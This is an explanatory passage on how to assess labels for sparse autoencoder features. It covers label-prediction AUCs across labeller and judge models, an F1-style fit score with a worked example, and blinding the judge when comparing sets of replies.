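The quality of a label also depends on which model writes it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tested how well labels predict a feature's activity in new text. For the 100 features with the largest ablation effects in Pythia-1.4B, the AUC was 0.55 when a Qwen model wrote the labels and a Mistral model judged them, and 0.67 when the two swapped roles. Removing the dominant direction raised these AUCs to 0.73 and 0.74, so some of the bad labels had come from features with no clear meaning.

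The researcher can check a label on the conversations being compared. Wang and colleagues give a language model a label with four passages that activate the feature and four that don't. If the label fits a share $r^+$ of the active passages and the judge correctly rejects it for a share $r^-$ of the inactive ones, the score is

$$I_f = \frac{2\,r^+ r^-}{r^+ + r^-}$$

A label such as "English text" scores zero if it fits every passage, because then $r^+ = 1$ and $r^- = 0$. Eight passages are too few to assess one important feature. With 50 active and 50 inactive replies, a label scores 0.72 if the judge accepts it for 45 of the active replies and rejects it for 30 of the inactive ones.

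The judge shouldn't know which replies activate the feature or which set they came from, and the researcher should calculate the score separately for each set. If the label "expressions of sympathy" fits 90% of the warm replies that activate the feature but only 30% of the neutral ones that do, the feature probably responds to something broader, such as apologies. A new label written from both sets should describe it better.
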